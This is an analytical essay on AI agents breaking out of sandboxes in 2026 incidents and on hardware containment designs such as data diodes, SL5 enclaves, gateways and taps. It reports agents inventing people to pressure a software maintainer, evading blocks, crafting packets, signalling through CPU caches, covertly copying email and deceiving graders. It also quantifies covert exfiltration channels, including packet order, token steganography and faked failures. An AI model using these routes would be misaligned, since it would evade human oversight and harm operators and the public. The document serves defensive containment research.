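In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through an anonymity network, and it shut down the runs within about an hour.

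According to OpenAI's account of the tests, AISI had switched on internet access partly so that agents could download tools. Many such tools are on GitHub, where the agent contacted the maintainer. A filter that allowed all GitHub traffic would have passed both the downloads and the deception. To block the deception but allow the downloads, the filter would have had to decrypt the traffic and pass only requests for listed files. AISI could have written that rule in software, and it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so its decision to leave this one open mattered more than the kind of filtering device.

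AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an October case in which Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked AI agents for the official answers to problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed for passwords and private records on the website of Epoch AI, which maintains a set of difficult mathematics problems. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address that Epoch AI had set up to observe them. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

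When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and reconnected. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other network routes and outside services. Blocking one address is a blocklist with a single entry, which would have been just as weak in hardware. An allowlist containing only the local copy would also have blocked the other routes.

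### What agents do when a filter blocks them

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes another case, which became public in November. The relay that connected an OpenAI research model's sandbox to approved services stopped working. The model then tried to bypass the sandbox's restrictions by building its own network packets and probing nearby cloud services for a way to the internet. If such packets had to pass through a strict hardware filter, it would drop any that didn't exactly match a permitted format.

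OpenAI found a similar pattern in the July incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that couldn't finish a task in the intended way were more likely to look for another way to do it.

A filter that blocks everything by default will make some tasks impossible, and the agents behind it may then put more effort into finding a forgotten wireless chip, a shared server or the management network. Probing will probably peak just after the filter fails and cuts off all traffic, which is also when staff will be tempted to connect a temporary replacement.

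### How much these cases can prove

The Hugging Face intrusion is well documented enough to prove, as a single case, that AI systems in 2026 could find unknown flaws in the software that confined them. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face detected the attack independently. When the two companies compared their records, they found the same stolen passwords, OpenAI server name and account on an outside service.

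Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Some early public accounts changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records one edit that replaced a firm claim about answer keys with a weaker statement about apparent connections. A case that now looks like a wrong setting could turn out to involve an unknown flaw, or the reverse.

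These figures are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, but the boundary was open in all six, so this isn't the chance that a model will get through a closed one. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, but those runs weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

Cases that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking, and the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Companies also decide which near misses to publish. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address but never ran them.

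The agents in these cases also weren't hostile in the sense that matters for a containment filter. They were trying to complete their tasks, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found attempts to deceive the automated graders but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. A hostile AI would have more reason to hide, and its successes would be less likely to appear in a public report.

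The Hugging Face intrusion is the only one of these cases in which agents clearly got out by exploiting unknown software flaws. Hardware filters could help in a larger share of future cases, because laboratories can prevent many configuration errors by checking more carefully, and unknown flaws will then account for more of the remaining incidents.

### How the laboratories changed their networks

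OpenAI's August 2026 plan bars high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. They may use only saved web content. OpenAI also removed the package server from the research environment and added a second, independent layer of network controls outside the sandbox. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July. The plan relies on virtual machines, gateways and firewalls, so the boundary still consists largely of software.

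On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to the series of incidents. OpenAI had used its own agents to attack the new arrangement. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did find unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences. However, a more capable AI might manage a difficult route, and an AI that needs only a few minutes outside might not need to hide.

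The agents also found a way to communicate without a network. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* explains that agents on separate virtual machines signalled to each other by changing how quickly a shared processor could fetch data. No network filter can detect this. An agent without internet access could use the channel to send data out through an agent that has access. The channel works only between programs on the same physical machine, so operators can prevent this by running the two kinds of agent on separate physical machines.

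Anthropic began limiting live internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. But according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Anthropic considers complex web research hard to imitate offline and thinks isolating the training infrastructure would be delicate and expensive. AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

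Isolation also makes researchers' work harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who says that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. A filter with fixed rules is poorly suited to this work unless the researchers agree on a few stable formats. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubts that this would be worthwhile for a company that did it alone.

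### Could data diodes have stopped the intrusion?

OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, claims that they could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta blames the intrusion on OpenAI's use of software alone to enforce the boundary. She proposes putting the agents in a closed zone with its own package server. Approved software would enter through a one-way link, and the agents would have no physical route out. She writes that this would have blocked the attack "at every stage".

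If a whole package collection were copied in through a diode in advance, agents could choose packages from it without sending requests outside. A 10-gigabit-per-second diode could deliver a 20-terabyte collection, for example, in about four and a half hours. OpenAI's stored copy of the web uses the same idea, and the company now says that most tests don't need the internet. The claim that a diode would have kept the agents off the internet is therefore plausible for this test.

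"At every stage" is an overstatement, because a diode on the outside connection wouldn't have kept the agents from leaving each other notes or taking over OpenAI's internal machines. Dutta also suggests keeping sensitive data in a protected zone and sending out only approved copies. Hugging Face could do that with some of its data, but it can't run its whole service over one-way links because its customers log in, upload files and expect responses.

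Imported software is also a risk. In Anthropic's case, one of the systems that ran the harmful package belonged to a security company. OPSWAT scans and cleans files before they cross the diode, but it does this with software. If a harmful package got through, the diode would still stop it from sending anything back, which is an advantage over a two-way connection.

Agents that have to use live services, such as a customer's database or a website whose prices change every minute, can't work this way. Their queries have to leave the closed zone, and adding a second diode for them makes the connection two-way. Whether an AI can misuse that connection depends on what checks the outgoing messages.

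Even an agent that needs no live services produces results that people want to see. For the July test, a pass or fail for each of the 898 tasks would fit in 113 bytes, which fixed logic could easily check. But the researchers also needed the agents' full records to find out that some agents had cheated. Those records are long texts written by the agents, and no simple circuit can judge whether they are safe to release. OpenAI could have its staff read them inside the closed zone, but that would again raise Adler's problem of moving the researchers to the data centre.

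## Designs for AI data centres and what they still let out

The results people need from an AI are often much smaller than its weights. The pass and fail marks from OpenAI's July test would fit in 113 bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft.

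SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND researchers defined in 2024. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at AI laboratories falls short of SL5, and on their present path they will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The group wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip in six months, so the first draft of the standard concentrates on the parts that take years to prepare.

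### A cap on outbound data

In the draft, staff develop, train and use models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and every computer that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Any experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the SL5 Network.

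Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate of outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend monitoring for hidden signals and unusual traffic, but the cap has to hold even if the monitoring detects nothing. The draft doesn't specify a circuit, but the hardware only has to count bits, so it can be as simple as the counter that limits the rate of the 16-byte messages described earlier. A limit set in a router's software would be a poor substitute, because an attacker who took over the router could raise it.

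The draft gives no number for the cap either, and leaves each organisation to choose one that suits its models and its enemies. A terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days to leave at 1 megabit per second, and 2.3 days at 40 megabits per second.

Ninety-three days may not be long enough, because a model could still be valuable after three months. A thief might also settle for a compressed copy. If the model still worked well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the theft would take 23 days. A laboratory might keep the same model in ten enclaves. An attacker who controlled all ten could send a different tenth of the weights from each, so a cap of 1 megabit per second on each enclave would delay the theft by only nine days. Operators should therefore cap the combined output of all copies of a model.

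The weights would reach only the outer network this way, and the attacker would still have to get them out of it. But many more people and programs have access to the outer network, so it would be unwise to assume this second step is difficult.

### Working under the cap

A cap of about 25 kilobits per second would stretch the theft of a terabyte to ten years. That is roughly one page of English text every second, which is more than a person can read but very little for a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can produce 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At about four bytes per token, that is 64 kilobits per second, so the cap would let through less than half of a single GPU's output.

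Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the output cap. The enclave can delete the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model could also send out a short experiment plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. They acknowledge in the draft that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and that otherwise an organisation needs other controls.

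A company couldn't sell access to a model protected inside such a network, because the public can't reach any part of the network. The draft answers that more of the most advanced models' value will come from research they do inside the laboratory. That may be right, but a company that depends on customers using its best model would have to keep at least one copy under weaker protection, which a thief would target.

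The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher examining a model's weights can't type a command, look at the result and try another. Every program has to pass testing and be signed before it runs. This denies attackers a very flexible tool, but it also slows down the people who study whether a model is hostile.

Training one model at several sites may be impossible. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Exchanging a terabyte of updates between two sites would take 93 days over the capped link, while a courier might take one. But sites in a training run normally exchange updates far more often than once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention training with daily exchanges by disk as a speculative possibility and list multi-site training among their main open questions.

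An AI could also get around the cap by persuading someone to divert one of the disks. It would still need the key to decrypt the disk, but it could get a terabyte out in an afternoon. The rules for handling disks therefore deserve as much attention as the cap.

### A packet's path through the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device is meant for data centres that do serve customers, so it has to let much more traffic through. It is meant to check compliance with agreements on AI, so the suspected cheat is the data centre's operator, and neither the operator nor the inspector trusts the other's equipment.

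Before a packet carrying part of an answer to a customer reaches the device, the two sides have already generated a supply of random numbers together. Each side's equipment picks a number and sends the other side a commitment, which hides the number but prevents the sender from changing it later. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks at random.

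The device uses these random numbers to overwrite the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely. A server that opens a connection can usually pick from about 28,000 port numbers, which can hide nearly 15 bits. The starting value for numbering the data in a connection can hide another 32 bits. The replacement values are random because outsiders could predict fixed ones and hijack connections. Where security doesn't depend on the value, as with the padding in short packets, the device writes zeros.

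The device keeps a table of the original and replacement values so that replies can get back to the sender. In TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, it also has to adjust the numbering of every later packet in both directions. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection, and the sender can influence part of what is stored there.

The device then holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule. This removes any message the sender put into the gaps between packets. Because the device transmits a fresh signal, it also removes anything hidden in the physical properties of the light.

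Next, a processor computes a hash of the payloads of a group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and the operator has to keep the payloads. The passive optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment, and they have no logic that could be hacked. In a common type, the cores of two glass fibres are fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other.

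Hashes can reveal their inputs if the inputs are predictable. If each hash covered one packet with a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash the packet for each of the 200,000 possible tokens and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens into each packet or hashing many packets together.

The inspector later chooses some hashes at random. In a secure facility, the operator supplies the original data for them and a separate set of computers repeats the work. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

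The gateway does not check whether a payload is harmful. A recipe for a poison would pass through and leave a correct hash behind. This makes sense for a treaty, because a government that wants to stay in it has to worry about being caught later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya, relies on this kind of deterrence, in which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. The threat of a later inspection would do little to deter an AI that has already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

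An operator guarding against its own AI could simplify the design, because the operator trusts its own equipment. One random number generator that the AI can't reach would replace the joint procedure, and nobody would need to hide the payloads from an inspector. But the operator would have to add a check of the payloads.

Nobody has tested the gateway as hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. According to the working draft, NetWarden is the most advanced active warden so far, and nobody has yet built an active warden as fixed FPGA logic.

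For the largest data centres, the designers would probably switch to rewriting ports and sequence numbers in software on many machines, because a single device would need too much memory to track all the connections. That would bring back the weakness of a software firewall, since an AI could try to take over the programs meant to remove its hidden signals.

### How much the gateway would leak

Cankaya and colleagues expect some hidden data to get through, and they estimate how much. They assume the attacker controls the whole data centre, which is a useful worst case for a hostile AI that has taken over its servers.

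The first estimate is of how much information an attacker can send out through the number of packets. The device collects packets for 10 milliseconds before sending them on, and a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in that time. The attacker can send any number up to this maximum, so the packet count in each batch carries about 19 bits, or roughly 1,900 bits per second.

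The order of the packets could carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. Most research on hidden timing signals, including the work on NetWarden, covers only one connection at a time and so leaves out this channel. Cankaya and colleagues call packet order the dominant timing channel but don't estimate its capacity. They propose that the device send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an order that the device sets. The attacker could then signal only by opening and closing connections. A quiet connection would presumably need dummy packets to fill its quota, which would waste bandwidth.

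The model's answers are a much bigger problem. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to these probabilities. A dishonest operator could instead pick tokens that encode stolen data. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token could carry up to 17 bits, although the answers would be gibberish.

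To catch this, the inspector can run the model again with the same random numbers and compare the answers. The second run may differ slightly, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. The inspector has to tolerate these small differences, so a careful cheat can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues used measurements by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate that about 0.1 bit per token can still leak.

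A leak of 0.1 bits per token adds up in a large data centre. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the leak is 40 megabits per second, enough for a terabyte in 2.3 days. It would be hard to notice from the volume of traffic. With 200 bytes of packaging around every token, the data centre sends out 640 gigabits per second, and the hidden data make up one part in 16,000 of that.

This is again a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the attacker controls every answer. The attacker also has to collect the answers, which normally go to many different customers. If accomplices receive 1 percent of them, the theft takes about 231 days. These figures assume that the inspector repeats the calculations. Without that check, a terabyte could leave in about 20 minutes at the theoretical limit of 17 bits per token.

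Repeating the computation more exactly would reduce the leak. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software in 2026 that gives identical results no matter which requests the computer processes together. If the second run matches the first bit for bit, the inspector doesn't have to tolerate any differences.

Even a perfect match wouldn't help much against a hostile model. The comparison can show that the operator didn't tamper with the model's choice of words, but if the model hides a message in its wording, the second run will produce the same words and the same message. The figure of 0.1 bit per token therefore doesn't apply here. If a model could hide one bit in each token, the same 200,000 GPUs could send out a terabyte in less than six hours. To send out its own weights, the model would first need to read them, so the servers should never give it access to those files, though it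 could still send out any other information it has.

The last estimate is for data leaked through faked hardware failures. An operator can cut off an answer and blame the hardware, and choosing where to stop an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can convey 13 bits. Judging by failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3, hardware fails about once per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 times a day for 200,000 GPUs. An attacker who stayed within that rate could send about 1 kilobit a day. The inspector could look for suspicious patterns of failures, or the gateway could add fake failures to obscure the signal.

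### Why short messages still get out

A low message rate makes it impractical to send out a large file but does little to stop a small one. The 16-byte messages described earlier have about 14.3 bits that the sender can choose. If the filter passes ten of them per second, an AI can send out about 143 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 1,770 years, while 1,000 bytes would take 56 seconds.

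The table applies the same arithmetic to the other rates.

| Route | Rate | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 200,000 GPUs, with replay checks | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Enclave with an illustrative cap | 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 8 milliseconds |
| Packet counts on one 100-gigabit link | 1,900 bits per second | About 130 years | 4 seconds |
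| Ten 16-byte messages per second | 143 bits per second | About 1,770 years | 56 seconds |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,250 bits per day | About 18 million years | 6.4 days |

A thousand bytes can hold about 170 words of English. That is enough for a stolen password, an instruction to an accomplice or a small program that downloads a bigger one. The AI could send a thousand bytes within a week even if it used only the faked failures.

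An AI that has to write in numbers from 0 to 10,000 needs a recipient who can decode the message, which is an obstacle if it has no accomplice. It could first try to recruit one through a channel that people read, such as a text field in a report.

A very low cap also lets people check everything that leaves. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of text per second, so one reader can keep up with an outbound link of 143 bits per second. The reader may miss a hidden meaning, or may be the person the AI wants to persuade. Still, a reviewer who sees every message has a much better chance of catching a harmful one than a reviewer who sees only a sample from a 100-gigabit link.

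The operators can calculate how long stealing the weights would take and set the cap low enough to make the theft hopeless. No cap above zero gives the same protection against a harmful sentence, so they also need the format check to limit the number of things the AI can say. They might, for instance, let it choose only among four tested operating plans, and accept that it may choose the wrong one.

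### Guillotine: redesigning the machine around the AI

A filter at the edge leaves the AI's computers as they are. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes redesigning them so that the AI has no direct access to any network, disk or GPU.

An ordinary cloud server runs its customers' programs and its own supervising software, the hypervisor, on the same processor cores. The programs can sometimes learn what the hypervisor is doing from traces it leaves in shared parts of the chip. Guillotine would run the AI's program on one set of cores, the model cores, and the hypervisor on another set with its own memory, which would have no physical connection to the model cores.

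When the AI wants to send a packet, it writes a request into a small shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core. Software on that core checks the request and, if it finds nothing wrong, operates the network card. The hypervisor can also stop a model core, read and change its memory, or run it one instruction at a time. It can prevent the AI from adding new program code while it runs, which should make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

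Software still does the checking, so Guillotine is a software firewall on specially designed hardware. The separate cores stop the AI from spying on the hypervisor or writing to its memory directly, but the hypervisor has to read requests that a hostile AI has written, and a bug in the code that reads them could let the AI take over the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want to keep the hypervisor small and prove it correct, as others have done with seL4. They also rely on a detector to recognise when the AI misbehaves but don't specify its design, so Guillotine would have the problems with such detectors described earlier.

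Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the first level, the AI can communicate under the normal rules. At the second, the operators restrict or record more of its traffic. The third cuts off all communication but keeps the AI in memory so that people can study it. The fourth switches off the power and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the machines, for example with fire or flooding.

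Seven administrators control these levels. It takes three of them to tighten the isolation and five to relax it. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of persuading each administrator, as in the earlier example, its chance of persuading at least five would be about 1 in 5,700, again assuming they decided independently. The hypervisor can raise the isolation level by itself but can't lower it. If the hypervisor loses contact with the administrators' console, the system disconnects the cables.

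These rules would also suit a hardware filter, whose management path could require five of seven people to approve a looser setting. The rules don't need special processors, but Guillotine as a whole does, and somebody would have to persuade a chip maker to build them. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype and no speed measurements. They acknowledge that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, and they want laws that require it for dangerous models or reduce the legal liability of companies that use it.

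An outbound rate cap in fixed logic would be a good addition to Guillotine. If the AI found a bug in the hypervisor, it could send whatever it liked to the network card, but still no faster than the cap allowed.

### Network taps and their cost

A network tap copies traffic for someone to examine and normally doesn't interfere with the original. It can't stop a message, but it can provide evidence that a filter has failed. Adding a tap to an existing data centre is also much easier than adding a new kind of processor.

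Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on all of a data centre's external connections would add less than 0.01 percent to its initial cost. Optical taps on the internal links would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the external connections and about $20 million to $150 million for the internal links.

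The chips in an AI data centre exchange so much intermediate data, so quickly, that the taps would have to record random samples instead of everything. A splitter also weakens the signal by diverting some of the light, and it isn't yet clear whether all links can tolerate this. Over distances of a few metres, data centres often use copper cables, which can't be split in this way. A copper tap has to decode and repeat the signal, which adds at least 60 nanoseconds at each step. Cankaya expects that it would take at least a year before manufacturing of such taps could begin.

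Taps are a mature technology. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and trading firms have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in such a system. The cost estimates are less certain. The low figure for outside connections assumes that their total traffic is at most about 100 times the expected traffic from customers' requests. According to Cankaya's working draft, the actual mix of traffic entering and leaving AI data centres is an open research question.

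Training is harder to monitor than answering customers' questions. A group of a few hundred chips can answer questions without exchanging much data with other groups, so taps around each group would capture short texts and files. During training, the whole cluster may have to work together, in which case the inspector has to treat it as one unit or tap the fastest links inside it.

The working draft proposes a tap that reads only a packet's headers and does not interpret the payload. Isolated computers would do the complicated analysis later. This resembles the division suggested earlier between a fixed check and a detector that changes often, and it would also suit containing an AI.

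Taps inside a data centre could also reveal activity that never passes through a filter at the edge. For example, a tap on the connection to OpenAI's package server would have recorded the notes that agents left each other there, but someone would still have had to read the recording in time.

### Encrypted traffic

Encryption makes it harder to check what a message contains, but a rate cap works just as well on encrypted messages because it only limits how many bits are sent.

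The Secure Gateway Device would usually sit just inside the computer that handles encryption for customers, where the traffic is readable. Some data centres also encrypt traffic between their own machines. There, the gateway can still rewrite the readable parts of the headers, but it records only encrypted payloads. Cankaya and colleagues would require the operator to store the keys so that an inspector can decrypt the payloads later. They also suggest generating the keys with the same joint random procedure as the header values, because an operator who can choose the keys freely could use that choice to hide information.

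Stored keys don't help much with containment, because a filter has to check each message before it leaves. Inside a locked and shielded building with no other connection, the simplest solution may be to leave the traffic between the AI and the filter unencrypted.

### Leaks around the gateway

These limits apply only to data that go through the gateway. To block the physical routes mentioned earlier, the enclaves in the SL5 draft would have radio shielding, filtered power supplies and no wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the enclaves need, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire protection that protected areas share.

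Military-grade shielding is hard to provide for a whole data centre. Cankaya notes in a working draft that manufacturers make the best power-line filters in small numbers, assembling and testing them mostly by hand. Cankaya considers keeping physical leaks below some kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. Operators could weaken the leaking signals with enclosures and filters, or drown them out with noise.

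A leak of 1 kilobit per second is far too slow for a terabyte of weights, but it can carry 1,000 bytes in eight seconds. A treaty inspector may be able to accept such a leak, because the results of most forbidden work are much larger than 1,000 bytes, but the operator of a hostile AI can't accept it if anyone outside is listening. A receiver would have to be close enough to pick up the signal, so an AI without human helpers might first have to take over a nearby device, such as a meter on the same power line.

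Physical leaks also determine how strict a cap is worth having. Reducing the network link from 1 megabit to 1 kilobit per second makes a theft take a thousand times as long. Reducing it further to 143 gains little if the power line can still carry 1,000 bits per second.
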